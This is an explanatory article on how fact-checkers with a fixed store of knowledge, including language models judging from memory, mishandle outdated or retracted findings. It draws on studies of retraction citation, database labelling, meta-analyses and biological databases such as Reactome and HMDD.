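# Fact-checkers with fixed knowledge and the persistence of outdated or retracted findings

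## How a checker with fixed knowledge works and how it goes wrong

A fixed-knowledge verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a claim by comparing it with a stored body of knowledge that does not update itself. The store may be a copy of Wikipedia, a curated scientific database, a list of official statements or an ontology, which is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations allowed between them. A language model that judges claims from memory works the same way, because its memory does not change after training. Developers use these programs to score the accuracy of AI systems and to select training data. They also use them as output filters, which sit between a system and its users and block, remove or label whatever fails.

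Large language models need such checks because they produce fluent text that is sometimes false or baseless, an error known as hallucination. Comparing the text with a trusted reference catches many of these errors, but a fixed reference, or snapshot, describes the world as of one date. After that date, journals retract papers, formally withdrawing them with a public notice. Later studies and ordinary events supersede other findings, usually without anyone attaching a notice to the old statement. A statement that the snapshot still presents as current after either event is stale. Stale and missing entries lead to false acceptance, where the verifier passes a claim that is wrong or no longer holds, and false rejection, where it fails a correct one.

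### From a text to a verdict

Most checkers for free text follow the same sequence, which *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and verdict. Retrieval here means fetching documents from a store and giving them to a model before it answers. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes the steps of FActScore, a widely used tool for scoring biographies. One language model splits each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each atomic fact, a search program fetches the five most relevant passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia. A second model receives the passages, the atomic fact and the question "True or False?", and the software takes whichever of the two words appears first in the reply as the verdict. The score is the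 share of atomic facts judged true. An output filter must also pass, block or label each claim after the verdict.

Errors can enter before the checker compares anything. FActScore's splitting step suits biographies, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that on general text it often produces claims that no outside source could settle. These claims then fail for reasons unrelated to their truth. Lage and Ostermann point out that the method also assumes the information in the store does not conflict. A store that holds both an old drug dose and its replacement violates that assumption, and the verdict may then depend on which one the search program ranks higher.

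None of these steps requires a date, but many claims are true only as of a particular date. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims taken from AI answers to 85 questions. They found that the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so they tied every label to a reference date. When they gave six models that date, the scores of three changed significantly in at least one setting. The other three showed no significant change in any setting, which suggests that a checker may not use a date even when it is given one.

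### Two verdicts or three

The simplest checkers have two verdicts, supported and not supported. Others divide the second into contradicted, if the store contains something incompatible with the claim, and unsupported, if the store neither supports nor contradicts it.

Separating contradicted claims from unsettled ones greatly changes what a failure means. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had the model gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample of 1,000 subjects against Wikipedia, which covered 567 of them. On the covered subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. A checker that could only pass or fail claims would have failed nearly a third of them, though Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of those failed claims. The unsettled share also grew from 4% one link away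 from the starting subject to 43% six links away, while the contradicted share never rose above 2%.

Some of the unsettled claims can certainly be true, but it is hard to know how many. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The reference text does not mention the manuscript date, so the addition counts as an "extrinsic" hallucination, even if it is accurate. Some claims remain unsettled even with more sources. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had an average of more than nine vetted web pages per claim and still could not settle 29.2% of the claims.

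Two-way verdicts are still used. *Stick to What You Know* applies one when building training data, so a missing entry can affect what the next model learns to output. In a human audit of automatic labels, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) counts "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported, because the checkers do. Where both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels given by VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. For verdicts based on Wikipedia, the two figures were almost equal, at 76% and 78%, so the imbalance does not hold for every checker.

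### What a missing entry means

The choice of verdicts depends on how the checker treats claims missing from its store, an older question from database theory. The closed-world assumption treats them as false, while the open-world assumption treats them as unknown. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a store with no entry for Leonard Nimoy acting in *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, he did not appear in it. The open-world assumption leaves the question unanswered, which is safer because film databases sometimes list only the main cast. This caution can seem absurd, as in an example from *Machine Knowledge* (2020), where a store with 500 Bob Dylan songs still has to answer "don't know" when someone asks whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless it lists another composer.

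For a checker that must pass or reject, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, turn the assumptions into two rules. Take a claim c with parts c₁ to cₙ, and a body of evidence E:

- Closed-world rule: accept c if and only if E supports every part cᵢ.
- Open-world rule: reject c if and only if E contradicts c.

The second rule goes further than the database version because it passes claims whose truth is unknown. Switching rules reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash instructions that ranged from lenient to strict. Stricter instructions led to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, and the model's ability to tell good claims from bad ones stayed about the same.

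A compromise is to close only the parts of the store that somebody has declared complete. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, give the example of a software service that may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but has no entry about approval. If the list of approvals is complete, the right action is to deny the request, and if not, to ask for more information. They tested six models on 960 such problems, stating the rule for missing entries each time, and counted a scenario as solved only when a model answered correctly under the open, closed and partly closed readings. On scenarios where the rule could change the answer, the success rate ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the version where models chose an action, five of the six asked for more information in over a fifth of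 the cases where the complete record already called for a denial.

A register of approvals is also complete only as of a certain date. If it was complete in January, a checker relying on it will wrongly reject a claim that something was approved in February. A common shortcut, the "partial completeness assumption", makes this worse. As *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes it, a store that lists at least one value for a property is treated as listing all of them. This works for a person's place of birth, but if a company has changed its head since last year, the checker will treat the old entry as evidence against the correct answer.

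### Three ways a store fails

A store that keeps a retracted finding causes false acceptance, because the checker passes claims that match the entry and nothing distinguishes that entry from any other. The finding may be true for some other reason, but the support that the store offers no longer exists. The same entry can also cause a false rejection when a new claim denies the finding.

When a finding has been superseded, the checker usually makes both errors, passing the old value and failing the new one. Three-way verdicts don't prevent this, because the new value conflicts with the store and is marked as contradicted, the verdict that users have most reason to take as proof of an error.

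When the store lacks a new finding, a closed-world checker rejects a claim that correctly states it, while an open-world checker lets the claim through. However, the open-world checker also lets through any old mistake that only the new finding would have exposed.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 900 true and 100 false. Fifty of the true claims are newer than the snapshot, and ten of the false ones are based on retracted papers that the store lists as valid. The checker makes no mistakes of its own and rejects any claim it cannot support.

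| Claims (invented figures) | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True, supported by the snapshot | 850 | 0 |
| True, newer than the snapshot | 0 | 50 |
| False, resting on retracted papers | 10 | 0 |
| False, other | 0 | 90 |
| Total | 860 | 140 |

The checker judges 940 of the 1,000 claims correctly. However, 50 of the 140 claims it rejects (36%) are correct, including every new finding in the batch. It also passes ten false claims that the store appears to support.

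The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as the system under test improves. If the system made only 20 false claims, two of them based on retracted papers, and still made 50 true claims that were too new for the store, the checker would reject 68 claims and be wrong about 50 of them, or 74%. An open-world checker, which rejects only claims that the store contradicts, can let more false claims through. If, among the original 1,000 claims, the store contradicted 60 of the 90 false claims not based on retracted papers, had nothing on the other 30, and contained nothing that conflicted with the new findings, this checker would pass all 900 true claims and 40 false ones, four times as many false claims as before.

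Real checkers also make mistakes unrelated to the age of their stores. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested one on 293 claims, using small stores built from the evidence human annotators had used, which made the right passage easy to find. The checker returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. In 33 of these cases, the judging model had been given the complete evidence. It abstained on 15, and on the other 18 the program's validation rules overturned a definite verdict. For one claim, the model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted it but entered "supported" in the verdict field, and the answer was replaced because no passage backed that verdict. The main tests used a single small model, although ten judging models from eight families also abstained and had verdicts overturned by the validation rules.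 A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of an old store until someone has examined what evidence the checker was given.

### How fast a snapshot ages

The simplest model of ageing assumes that a constant share r of the stored facts changes each year, so the share that still holds after t years is about exp(−rt). At 5% a year, roughly 90% of a snapshot still holds after two years, 78% after five and 61% after ten, and half is out of date after about 14 years. *HALO* (2025) uses the same idea to filter stored facts. It estimates their half-life from past updates and removes a fact when its remaining weight falls below a threshold. The formula doesn't estimate the rate of new discoveries that had no earlier version in the store.

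Some things do decay at a constant rate. *DecLiNe* (2014) reports that links between articles in five large Wikipedias disappeared with a half-life of about 23 months, so about 30% were gone within a year. When the rate is constant, a link's age doesn't affect its chance of disappearing, so one that has lasted five years is exactly as likely to vanish next month as one added yesterday.

Most knowledge changes at less uniform rates. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) kept its COVID-19 guidance under continuous review, and McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, measured how long 1,182 of its recommendations lasted. The median was 739 days, but advice about drugs lasted 335 days and advice about other treatments 775. An earlier study of ordinary NICE guidelines had found a median of 60 months. The formula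 fails when a store mixes such groups, because the fast-changing facts go out of date early and those that remain are mostly durable. If half of a store changes at 1% a year and half at 20% (invented figures again), 52% of it still holds after ten years, whereas the average rate of 10.5% predicts 35%.

Facts can also expire together. Half of the NICE recommendations had ended by day 739 and three quarters by day 781. At a constant rate, it would have taken until day 1,478 for three quarters to end. The recommendations probably ended so close together because NICE sometimes withdrew whole guidelines, which ended every recommendation in them at once. US medical guidelines show a similar late drop. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* summarises a study of 17 of them, in which Shekelle and colleagues estimated that at most 90% were still valid after 3.6 years and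 that about half were out of date after 5.8. If a tenth had gone out of date in the first 3.6 years and the rate had stayed constant, it would have taken nearly 24 years for half to do so.

In other stores, the risk falls with age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and found that a lead sentence lasted a median of 43 days before an editor replaced it with something noticeably different, while category labels lasted about 20 years. Among the items that editors did replace, the longer an item had lasted, the less likely it was to be replaced next. These figures track changes of wording, which don't necessarily correct facts. Karhade also used artificial data to test a search program that lowers the ranking of facts as they age, using one rate for all of them. Its ranking score fell from 0.274 to 0.015, largely because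 it gave low rankings to old facts that were still true. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below the score with no adjustment for age.

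## Retracted papers that go on being cited

A retraction should be the easiest kind of expiry to catch because it comes with a dated public notice, but the notice and the paper circulate separately. Copies of the paper remain in databases, on websites and on researchers' computers, and new articles go on citing it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined 400 papers drawn at random from nearly 53,000 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 found in OpenAlex, an open index of research publications, 212 (53%) had been cited at least once in a work published a year or more after the retraction. Half of the papers had no more than one such citation, but a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 in total.

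### One falsified trial, 11 years later

In 2005, Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues published a clinical trial in the journal *Chest* that appeared to show that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The journal retracted the paper in 2008, after the authors' university determined that Matsuyama had falsified data. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist then at the University of Illinois, and her team tracked the paper's citations through 2019. According to a 2021 news release from the University of Illinois, *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds*, the team found 148 publications that cited the trial directly and 2,542 that cited one of those. They could read 112 of the post-retraction citations in context, and 96% of these did not mention the retraction.

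Only five publications mentioned the retraction, and members of Schneider's team had written three of them. The other two were a survey of retracted drug research and a review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence.

Unlike most retracted papers, this one was cited more after its retraction. Schneider attributes the increase to its being the first supposed randomised trial on a question with very little earlier research. An author who wanted to cite a trial on omega-3 and COPD had no other trial to use.

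The error also spread to papers that never cited the trial. More than 41% of the citations that left out the retraction described the trial's methods or results in detail. Schneider's team read 152 later publications that cited 35 of these detailed accounts. In 23, they found statements that seemed to come at least partly from the falsified trial, and 18 of the 23 had taken them from the same review article. One was a laboratory study of lung repair after exposure to dust, which cited the review for the idea that omega-3 diets may help people with COPD. Checking that study's reference list against a register of retractions would not reveal the problem, because the list doesn't include the retracted trial.

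If retracted papers were deleted from a fact-checker's store, the review would remain, and the checker would still find a passage that supports the false claim. To prevent this, the store would need a record of which statements depend on which papers.

### How often authors acknowledge a retraction

Retracted papers continue to be cited across biomedicine. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) started from 7,813 papers listed as retracted in August 2020 in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. They used a dataset built from the full text of about two million open-access articles to find every sentence or table cell that cited one of these papers, which they call a citation context. Of the 48,134 citation contexts, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction. Leaving out the retraction year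 gave authors time to learn of the notice before submitting their manuscripts.

To find acknowledgments of the retraction, Hsiao and Schneider searched each citation context for "error" and for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr". They also searched the five sentences on either side for the "retract" and "withdr" words, and looked for articles that cited the retraction notice together with the paper. They then read every match and discarded false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms" and "error rate". If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all of its mentions of that paper as acknowledging it. Even with this generous rule, only 722 of the 13,252 contexts (5.4%) qualified.

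The search would miss an author who called a paper "discredited" without using any of the chosen words or citing the notice, so the true share of citations that mention the retraction may be slightly higher. It is unlikely to be much higher for ordinary retractions, since an earlier study of 265 retracted papers put it at about 4%. Authors mention famous retractions more often because they have heard about them. After *The Lancet* fully retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism in 2010, about 72% of the citations in one study documented the retraction.

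Citing a retracted paper can also be proper. Hsiao and Schneider sorted the 722 passages that acknowledged a retraction by purpose and found that 453 presented the paper as related work, 62 used it as an example of problematic science and 35 explained why a review had excluded it. These counts are approximate, because a second coder who labelled 100 of the passages agreed only fairly well with the first. The many citations that don't mention the retraction are harder to defend, though a few may refer only to a general idea that has other support.

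A claim in a retracted paper can still be right. One article in Hsiao and Schneider's sample mentioned a retracted study that had linked a blood marker to lung cancer patients' response to a drug, but noted the retraction and added that other evidence had since supported the finding. A checker that rejected every claim in a retracted paper would wrongly reject this one. Such cases may not be rare, because journals retract papers for many reasons. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) surveys studies that attribute between 22% and 54% of retractions to problems with methods or data. The others involve plagiarism and other breaches of research ethics, which may leave the results intact.

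### Why the notice does not reach readers

An author who searches for a paper may see no sign that a journal has retracted it. In *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2021) searched six databases used to find biomedical literature for 150 retracted articles, three from each of the 50 journals with the most retractions in PubMed.

| Database | Articles included, out of 150 | Articles labelled as retracted |
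|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Ovid MEDLINE | 150 | 150 (100%) |
| Web of Science | 138 | 82 (59%) |
| Scopus | 146 | 73 (50%) |
| ProQuest PsycINFO | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| EBSCO CINAHL | 23 | 0 (0%) |

Suelzer and colleagues chose the articles by searching PubMed for records that it already labelled as retracted, so PubMed was almost certain to score 100%, and the audit can't show how many retractions it misses. The same problem affects the score for Ovid MEDLINE, which draws largely on the same records. The result for CINAHL, a database for nursing and related professions, is based on only 23 articles. The figures for Scopus and Web of Science are more reliable, and they show that a researcher using either one would have seen no label on 40% to 50% of the retracted articles it held.

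Publishers' own websites did better, but 18 of the 150 PDFs had no label. Unlabelled PDFs matter because researchers save and share them, and a copy saved before the retraction stays unlabelled. Even a researcher who looks for the notice may not find it. When Schneider's team searched for the Matsuyama trial by title on ScienceDirect, which is run by the retraction notice's publisher, the notice was 82nd of 194 results.

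Retraction labels also get lost when records move from one system to another. Bakker and colleagues report that publishers and databases had no widely used standard for recording retractions, and that retraction notices are often vague or euphemistic. In a comment on an article by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, one reader described exporting the records of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science in bulk. The word "retracted" appeared only in the article-type field, and the reader's reference manager, EndNote, did not raise its usual alert.

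Some authors cite a paper before any retraction notice exists. Bakker and colleagues found that retraction comes nearly 33 months after publication on average, and by then other researchers may already have the paper in their notes and reference lists. A final check before publication could still catch the retracted citation, but Schneider said in 2021 that journals rarely scanned reference lists for retracted work.

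In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested whether retracted papers would be cited less if authors who had already cited them were told about the retraction. Their randomised trial covered nearly 16,000 retracted papers. For half, an automated system called RetractoBot emailed the authors who had cited them, sending about 247,000 messages in early 2024. For the other half, it sent nothing. Over the following year, the two groups of papers received new citations at almost the same rate, even though 80.6% of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question in the email had not known about any of the retractions it listed.

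The emails may have reached the wrong people, since they went to authors who had already cited the papers, while new citations can come from anyone. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) describes a model by LaCroix and colleagues that suggests why newcomers are hard to warn. In the model, people meet at random and pass on what they have recently learned. News of a retraction interests only those who already believe the finding, so nobody learns of the retraction first. People also stop passing on old news after a while, so some pick up the false finding and never hear of the retraction.

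### Whether a retraction lowers citations

Papers usually receive fewer citations as they age, so a drop after a retraction is weak evidence that the notice worked. Hsiao and Schneider compared retracted papers with others with the same publication years and citation counts. They counted a paper as active in a given year if anyone cited it in that year or later. Between 2013 and 2020, the active share fell from 80% to 25% among retracted papers, but it also fell from 60% to 26% among the others. Both declines are partly due to this method, because some papers that looked inactive in 2020 will have been cited after the data ended.

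A rise in citations after retraction can also be misleading. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes, and reports that about 30% were cited more often after retraction than before. But publishers had retracted many of these papers soon after publication, when they would have had little time to attract citations.

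A fair test needs similar papers that journals did not retract. Hugo Studd and three colleagues attempted one in a 2026 preprint, which Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. The four had reported all 172 to the journals in 2019, alleging irregular data, unethical conduct and other problems. The journals retracted 23 of the papers and attached expressions of concern, which warn readers of possible problems without withdrawing the paper, to 38. Another 41 received some other editorial notice. The remaining 70 had no notice and served as the comparison.

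Citations rose steadily for both flagged and unflagged papers, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and then declined in similar ways. Studd and colleagues found little evidence that any type of notice made a meaningful difference. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, close to when citations would have peaked anyway, so anyone looking only at the retracted papers could easily have attributed the decline to the retractions.

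The comparison includes only 23 retractions, and all of the papers share an author. If the allegations put people off Asemi's work in general, citations of the unflagged papers would have fallen too, hiding any effect of the notices. Some of the notices may also have had few readers. In a comment on the article, the preprint's authors wrote that two publishers had posted many of their editors' notes on article webpages, but the notes had not reached the indexing services. They believe the result applies more widely, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Schneider told Retraction Watch that she was less convinced.

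Larger comparisons do find that retraction reduces citations. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites a study by Kühberger and colleagues in which retraction cut citations by about 60% compared with unretracted papers, which would still leave about four of every ten expected citations.

The effect of a retraction also depends on how well known the paper was. Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 retracted papers with about 650,000 others from the same year, journal or conference, and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the year of the retraction. Over the next five years, the retracted papers with more earlier citations lost more citations relative to their matches. This is partly because they had more to lose, but papers with more than 30 earlier citations also lost a larger proportion than those with one to eight. Highly cited papers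 attracted more online attention around the time of their retraction, which fits the idea that news of a retraction spreads best among people who already know the finding. Retraction notices are therefore least effective for obscure papers, whose errors a developer checking a store by hand is also least likely to recognise.

### Retracted trials inside meta-analyses

Meta-analyses allow a direct test of whether a retracted result changed anyone's conclusions, which citation counts don't show. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several trials into one estimate, so other researchers can remove a trial and repeat the calculation. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, a study known as VITALITY. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, 312 of which had contributed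 data to meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. They reproduced the original results of 3,902 meta-analyses, then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results.

Many of these meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review, so Xu and colleagues adjusted their percentages for the overlap. They estimated these effects of removing the retracted trials:

| Change in the combined result | Share of meta-analyses |
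|---|---|
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most of the results therefore kept their direction and significance, but about one in five did not. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most likely to change. The reason for the retraction made little difference. The effect reversed direction in 8.5% of the meta-analyses whose retracted trials had data problems and in 8.0% of the others. Removing any trial can change a close result, so these percentages measure how much the results depended on the retracted trials, not how many of the original conclusions were false.

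Two meta-analyses in a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery depended heavily on retracted trials. One compared droperidol with granisetron and found a 36% difference in the risk of nausea across 19 trials. After Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and these showed no clear difference. The other compared how often droperidol and a placebo caused dizziness. Journals had retracted all eight of its trials, so no evidence remained. A checker with an up-to-date store should call a claim about dizziness unsupported, but one using the original review would still treat the question as answered.

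Retracted trials can also hide a difference between treatments. A 2014 review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of dominant ovarian follicles patients developed. Its four trials together showed no clear difference, but excluding the retracted trial revealed a small, statistically clear difference. A fact-checker relying on the original result could therefore reject a claim that the remaining evidence supports.

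Xu and colleagues also searched for clinical guidelines that had used the most seriously affected reviews, the 68 in which at least one result had reversed direction and either changed in statistical significance or remained significant. They found 157 guideline documents that drew on these reviews. A guideline may have used a different part of a review, so these documents did not necessarily give bad advice. The guideline that cited the 2006 review, for example, did not use the comparison of droperidol with granisetron.

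Other studies give lower or higher figures, depending on what they count. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises a 2025 review by Possamai and colleagues in which removing retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes an earlier study of 229 meta-analyses that cited retracted papers, in which removing the retracted data made no significant difference. But according to Bakker and colleagues, only 22% of those 229 had included the retracted data in their calculations. Bakker and colleagues also describe 22 meta-analyses of the drug apixaban in which removing one clinical trial affected by fabricated data would change more than half of the analyses. The effect of removing a study depends on how much other evidence there is, so an overall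 average is a poor guide to any one claim.

Checking for retractions before publication would have prevented only some of these errors. Of the 847 reviews in the VITALITY study, 324 came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials, and a search of the registers could have caught these. The other 523 included trials that were retracted only after the reviews came out. A store built from such reviews has the same problem. Some researchers are trying to predict retractions, and *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) tests citation links as a warning sign.

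Reviews that become outdated are rarely corrected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Direct warnings don't help much. Bakker and colleagues describe a study that alerted review authors who had cited retracted clinical trials, and a year later 89% of the reviews were still uncorrected.

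## Retracted papers in biological databases

Biologists often look up a finding in a database instead of reading the paper that reported it. Specialists called curators build many of these databases by reading papers and entering each finding as a short record that programs can search. HMDD, for example, links human diseases to microRNAs. According to *HMDD v3.0*, the curators searched PubMed for papers containing "microRNA", "miRNA" or "miR" and read the abstracts. For each reported link, they recorded the microRNA, the disease, the evidence and the paper's PubMed number. They also standardized the names so that users could combine findings from different papers.

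If a journal later retracts the paper, PubMed changes its own entry, but the record in HMDD stays the same unless someone looks up the number again. People can add new papers to the database without doing that. A program that searches HMDD will find a microRNA, a disease and a type of evidence, just as it would for a sound paper.

A database that stores a PubMed number with every record can automatically compare its sources with a list of retractions, which makes records based on retracted papers easy to find. In the omega-3 case, by contrast, a reader could trace some of the errors only through a chain of citations.

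### Reactome's audit

Reactome is a database that describes human biology as a network of molecular reactions, grouped into pathways such as those of the immune system. In September 2025, it contained 16,002 reactions and cited 41,373 publications. *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes scripts that check every publication Reactome cites. The scripts flag a publication if PubMed gives its type as "retracted publication" or if it appears in the Retraction Watch database.

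It helps to check both Retraction Watch's database and PubMed, because either may miss a retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that Retraction Watch's database labelled only 766 of the review's 887 retracted papers as retractions, so a script that used that database alone would have missed about one in seven. It is unclear how many PubMed misses, because Suelzer and colleagues tested it only on papers it had already labelled as retracted.

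Cost used to be another obstacle. Willighagen (2025), in *Retracted articles in Wikidata*, recalls that he and a colleague once could not afford Retraction Watch's data. Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for publications, later acquired the database and made it freely available. Willighagen now uses it to label retracted articles in Wikidata, a general database of facts that volunteers edit. He counted 499 statements there that cited a retracted article as support, and found that two of his own papers cited retracted work.

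Reactome's scripts found 62 retracted papers among 39,806 references. Curators judged 51 of them unusable and kept the other 11, which fits the earlier point that some retractions leave a paper's results intact. Of the 90 reactions affected by the retractions, the curators left 6 unchanged, revised 66 and removed 18. They also checked 129 written descriptions of pathways and reactions and made 108 revisions.

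### Does careful selection explain the low numbers?

Ragueneau and colleagues call the impact "remarkably low" and suggest that two of Reactome's editorial policies may explain it. Curators cite only a minimum set of authoritative publications that represent the expert consensus, and outside reviewers check the result. Whenever possible, curators also base each reaction on two or more independent expert views.

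Reactome's references include a higher proportion of retracted papers than PubMed as a whole, so the available figures don't suggest that choosing authoritative papers keeps out unreliable work. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that journals had retracted 14,717 of the 24.5 million papers that PubMed indexed between 1999 and 2022, or 6.0 in every 10,000. At that rate, about 24 of Reactome's 39,806 references would be retracted papers. The actual number is 62, or 15.6 per 10,000, which is slightly above the 13.1 for cancer research, the disease category with the highest rate.

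This comparison is rough because Reactome ran its check later, after a record year for retractions in 2023, and used Retraction Watch's list as well as PubMed's. The choice of list can make a large difference. In *Retractions of publications in radiomics*, the retraction rate for radiology papers ranged from 3.2 to 10.0 per 10,000, depending on the database searched. Reactome's references may therefore be no worse than similar papers elsewhere, but the audit is not evidence that they are better.

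The policy of using more than one expert view should protect reactions after a retraction, because the remaining sources can still support them. Reactome has about 2.6 references per reaction, and 72 of the 90 affected reactions stayed in the database, though 66 of those needed revision. Ragueneau and colleagues don't say whether a typical revision replaced a reference or changed the reaction itself, or how many of the 18 removed reactions had only one source. The policy worked well if most revisions only replaced a reference, but less well than the survival figure suggests if most changed the reactions.

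The impact was low mainly because only 90 of 15,591 reactions (0.6%) relied on retracted papers. Of those 90, 18 (one in five) had to be removed. A fact-checker using Reactome before the audit would rarely have encountered one of those 18, but it would have accepted any claim that matched one.

### Retracted papers in microRNA databases

The microRNA review looked at databases in a field with far more retractions. In early October 2021, it found 251 retracted articles among the 19,281 used by HMDD, and 116 among those used by miRTarBase, which records the genes that each microRNA regulates. Both databases treated data from these articles like data from any other article. The review adds that such databases had no proper procedures for removing retracted information, even where curators had copied it accurately.

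The review prints miRTarBase's total as "86 60", almost certainly a misprint for 8,660. It cites the 2018 version of the database, and 8,660 falls between the 4,966 source articles that *miRTarBase 2016* gives and the 13,389 that *Machine learning in the development of targeting microRNAs in human disease* gives for a release in 2021. If the total was 8,660, the two microRNA databases had nearly identical rates.

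| Collection | Retracted papers | All papers | Retracted per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, 1999–2022 | 14,717 | 24,542,394 | 6.0 |
| Reactome | 62 | 39,806 | 15.6 |
| HMDD, October 2021 | 251 | 19,281 | 130 |
| miRTarBase, October 2021 | 116 | 8,660 (probable) | 134 |

HMDD's rate was about eight times Reactome's. Their editorial policies may explain part of the difference, since HMDD's curators searched for every relevant paper and worked from abstracts, whereas Reactome's chose a few papers for each reaction. But microRNA research also has an unusual number of retractions. It accounted for 48% of the genetics retractions in Retraction Watch's database in 2020 and 68% in 2022. Of the 887 retracted papers in the review, 290 came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research and authorship. Even a careful curator in this field would have had many more bad papers to avoid. Separating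 the two causes would require comparing HMDD's rate with the rate for all microRNA papers.

The 2021 counts may also be out of date. *miRTarBase 2025* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer release of miRTarBase. *Machine learning in the development of targeting microRNAs in human disease* mentions a September 2022 release of HMDD but still gives the number of source papers as 19,280, only one fewer than in the 2021 count. This suggests that nobody had removed the 251 retracted articles, unless the number comes from an older release.

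Retracted records in HMDD can affect more than the people who look them up, because researchers widely use the database to train and test programs that predict links between microRNAs and diseases. If a link rests only on a retracted paper, a program that predicts it will be marked correct, while one that learned from sound papers and left it out would be marked down. The score then partly measures how well a program reproduces retracted findings, although 251 articles out of 19,281 would probably change most scores only slightly.

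The review also warns that thousands of articles citing the microRNA databases may contain retracted data. In September 2021, PubMed listed 309 articles that cited miRTarBase. That is an upper limit on the number affected by miRTarBase, since an article can cite the database without using any of the retracted records.

### Relations extracted by machine

Curators can notice a warning while reading a paper, but SemMedDB, a database from the US National Institutes of Health, relies on software to extract findings from PubMed. The software turns sentences into relations with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "imatinib TREATS mastocytosis". *Predatory Medicine* (Saini and Saxena, 2022) examined a version that covered PubMed up to June 2018 and held nearly 98 million rows of relations.

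Saini and Saxena searched the database for "Retracted:", a prefix that some publishers add to the title of a retracted paper. The search returned 538 rows from the table of sentences and 398 from the table of relations. The software appears to have processed these titles like any other sentence. If a title read "Retracted: Drug A reduces inflammation", for example, the software could store the relation between the drug and inflammation without recording that the paper was retracted.

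The 398 rows are a tiny part of SemMedDB, but the database probably contains more rows from retracted papers. Many retracted papers have no such prefix, and even where a publisher adds one to the title, a relation taken from the abstract comes from a sentence without it. A better count would identify retracted papers by their PubMed IDs, as Reactome's scripts can.

Counting retracted papers in PubMed requires the right label, and two are easy to confuse. PubMed labels a withdrawn paper a "retracted publication" and the notice announcing the withdrawal a "retraction of publication". Saini and Saxena report 8,289 retracted publications in PubMed, but they searched for the second label, so they counted notices. A script that used the same label to clean a database would collect the PubMed IDs of the notices and leave most of the retracted papers in place.

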